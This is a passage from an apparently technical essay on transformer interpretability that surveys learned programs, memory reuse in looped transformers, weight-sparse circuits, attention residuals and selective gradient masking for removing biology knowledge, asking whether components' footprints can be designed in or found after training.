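The learned programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven harder tasks, such as reversing or sorting a short sequence. Accuracy was 76% on the hardest, listing tokens by frequency. These inputs had at most 8 or 16 tokens. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the most difficult setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training procedure, because for many of the tasks a person can write a perfect program of this kind, but training fails to find it. The restrictions do not always lower performance. For recognising names in news articles, the learned program scored 76.1 on the standard measure and an ordinary small transformer scored 70.5.

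Width is again a problem. If every variable has k possible values, a model with L layers of H heads needs (2 + LH)k dimensions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. A model with that many heads and 32 values per variable would need 4,672 dimensions before counting any MLP layers, about six times GPT-2 small's width.

Exact footprints did not make the programs easy to understand. One model that sorts sequences became about 300 lines of Python, with many rules of thumb. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. A reader can see exactly which variables the head uses but may not understand why it uses them. Later work in this direction includes *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts readable programs from a model called the Discrete Transformer.

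### Reusing cells of the stream

Appending a new variable for every result uses up dimensions quickly. A program would free old cells and reuse them, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* how a transformer could do this. They study transformers that repeat a block of layers, with the number of repetitions growing logarithmically with input length. They prove that such a transformer can, for example, determine whether two points in a graph are connected.

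Layers add to the stream, so values left over from one pass would corrupt the next. The construction therefore needs what Merrill and Sabharwal call memory management. A layer may store a result only in cells that contain 0, which serve as free memory, and a later layer must reset temporary cells to 0.

Normalisation complicates both steps. If a cell contained only the number 3, a layer that read and normalised that cell alone would recover only its sign. The construction therefore stores 3 as (3, 1, −3, −1). Normalisation rescales these four numbers but preserves the ratio of 3 to 1. A layer deletes a vector by reading it and writing the negative of what it read, which works only if normalisation has not changed the vector. A second layer therefore first replaces the stored vector with its normalised form. This requires computing the 3 again, so the cells it was computed from must still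 be intact.

Their procedure for dividing small integers takes seven layers, the last of which only clears temporary values. The proof also assumes that each layer can select cells and normalise only those. The divisor used in normalisation then depends only on cells that the layer reads, which removes the main obstacle to exact footprints in a normalised stream.

Merrill and Sabharwal chose these weights by hand. They also trained transformers to test how deep a network has to be, but they didn't test whether a network learns to manage memory this way. The construction shows that a transformer can reuse its stream safely, and how much bookkeeping that takes. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once, so it can leave old values in place while there is still room.

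### Networks with few connections

A less strict approach lets training determine the variables but limits the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

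This gives the stream preferred axes, because a matrix of mostly zeros would generally lose them if we rotated the stream. Gao and colleagues call these axes channels. If we ignore normalisation, a neuron with three nonzero input weights reads the same three channels whatever the input, so its footprint is a short list we can read off the weights.

To compare these models with ordinary ones, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the task loss below a fixed limit, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

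The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections in total, including the nine. The test with averages covers only one context, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, but the count of 41 comes from the weights and holds for every input. To rule out direct interference with this circuit, one would have to examine the other 32 connections.

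Other circuits are less isolated. A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components omitted from the simplified description add another 1,217. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. Few of the weights are nonzero, but the attention head still reads from every earlier position.

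*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

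### Outputs that stay separate

The designs so far pay for separation with performance or size. One recent change to the transformer separates what layers write and improves performance. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, stopped adding all the layers' outputs into one sum. Their model keeps each output as a separate vector, and the input to layer l is a weighted average:

h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_{l−1}v_{l−1}

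Here v₀ is the token's initial vector and the other vectors are the outputs of earlier layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. The weights α come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the stored vectors and on a query, and each layer has its own learned query.

In an ordinary residual stream, writes of 8 and −3 along the same direction leave only their sum, 5. With attention residuals, both numbers remain available to later layers. A layer that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 receives 6.9, and one that weights them equally receives 2.5. No layer can erase another's output for later layers. The first condition for a footprint, that a component changes nothing outside its own part of the state, therefore holds exactly for whole layers, but not for single heads, because the heads in a layer still add their results together.

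This does little to satisfy the second condition, about what a component depends on. No weight is zero, so each layer depends at least slightly on every earlier output, and it receives them mixed together in the same dimensions. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that when the stored vectors are running sums, the largest weight in deep layers falls to about 0.2, because neighbouring sums are nearly alike. When the stored vectors are separate outputs, the largest weight stays near 0.6, which leaves about 0.4 for the other outputs.

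The weights also don't show which outputs matter. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) removed groups of stored vectors from a 0.6-billion-parameter model while it answered simple lookup questions. In the MLP layers, the token's initial vector had an average weight of 0.23, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 6.4. The most recent outputs had a weight of 0.60, but removing them lowered the log-probability by only 1.3. Removing another group, with a weight of about 0.09, had no detectable effect. This may be partly because the softmax compares normalised vectors but the average uses the originals, so a long vector can count for more than its weight suggests. The experiment used one trained model and 200 artificial prompts.

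Keeping every output takes memory, as *Depth Memory* (2026) points out. The Kimi Team's practical version therefore divides the layers into about eight groups and adds up the outputs within each group, so layers in the same group still share a sum. This version predicted text as well as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation, and it ran less than 2% slower. The team trained a 48-billion-parameter model this way, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger one with groups of eight layers. Raschka, in *attention residuals*, calls the improvements consistent but modest and puts the training overhead at about 4%.

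*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) goes further and cuts the stream into fixed blocks, usually eight. A layer can then take one block mainly from layer 3 and another mainly from layer 20, with no extra parameters. In a billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss by 0.14 nats, raising the probability of the correct next token by about 15% on average. Most of that gain came from attention residuals themselves. On a second set of training texts, however, the version without blocks did worse than an ordinary model of this size, while the version with blocks kept its advantage. Using sixteen blocks halved the gain, and training ran at 55 to 88% of normal speed.

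The definition of a footprint also requires fixed blocks. But after the layer selects a source for each block, it joins the blocks and multiplies them all by its matrices, so its footprint still includes every block.

### Limits on what training may change

A different kind of restriction applies to the weights during training. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends the updates from chosen training examples to chosen parts of a network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a successor, selective gradient masking, on a model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers confined the updates from articles labelled as biology to a designated set of parameters so that they could remove the model's knowledge of biology.

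The restriction is like a modifies clause in which the state is the network's parameters and each training step is a procedure. A step on a labelled biology article may change only the designated parameters. The size of the change still depends on all the other parameters, so the clause limits writes but not reads.

The usual alternative is to remove biology articles from the training data. When some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking removed more knowledge of biology than this did for the same loss of other knowledge. Unlabelled biology articles still mostly changed the designated parameters, apparently because the relevant knowledge was already there. The mask guarantees this result for labelled articles, but for unlabelled ones it is only an observed tendency.

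None of this restricts the activations. When the trained model runs, the designated parameters can read anything in the residual stream, and every later component can read what they write. Deleting the designated parameters may therefore disturb behaviour unrelated to biology, and the experiments measure how much. The method can still be useful for removing a capability, but it doesn't let anyone analyse the remaining components separately.

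### Designing footprints in or finding them afterwards

Software offers examples of both approaches. Rust's rules make programmers keep data separate from the start. Infer's method recovered specifications for much of Linux, which nobody had written with separation logic in mind. But Linux already had memory cells with fixed addresses, and its programmers had reason to keep data structures separate because they had to understand their own code. That reason doesn't apply to training, which reduces a loss. In the compressed sorting model, training changed how a variable was stored when dimensions were scarce.

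Partial restrictions can also fail because the network can still mix features in ways they don't block. Barez and colleagues describe softmax linear units, a 2022 activation function intended to make each neuron respond to fewer unrelated features by having the neurons in a layer compete. The competition reduced many neurons to very low activations, but these still carried mixtures of features, and the next normalisation step amplified them. Tracr and the learned programs avoid this by restricting every route through the network.

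The best argument for finding footprints after training is that the models people use already exist, and nobody will retrain them at 100 times the cost. Some restrictions can also be added after training. Barez and colleagues report that fine-tuning can make a trained model's heads attend to only a few tokens with little loss in performance. That would shorten the list of positions each head reads from, but not the list of directions.

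Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between them. In the sparse model they changed the channel that records the kind of quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. The bridge produced a direction that matters for this behaviour, but the test does not show which components use it or what else those components depend on.

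So far, every exact footprint smaller than the whole stream at a token position has come from networks designed to have one, and those networks are far too small to be useful language models. The case for design would be much stronger if someone trained a capable model in which each component could read only a few of the separately stored outputs. Attention residuals already provide the separate outputs with little overhead, and the switches in Friedman and colleagues' programs are one way to restrict the reads. However, training those switches has not yet worked beyond small problems.
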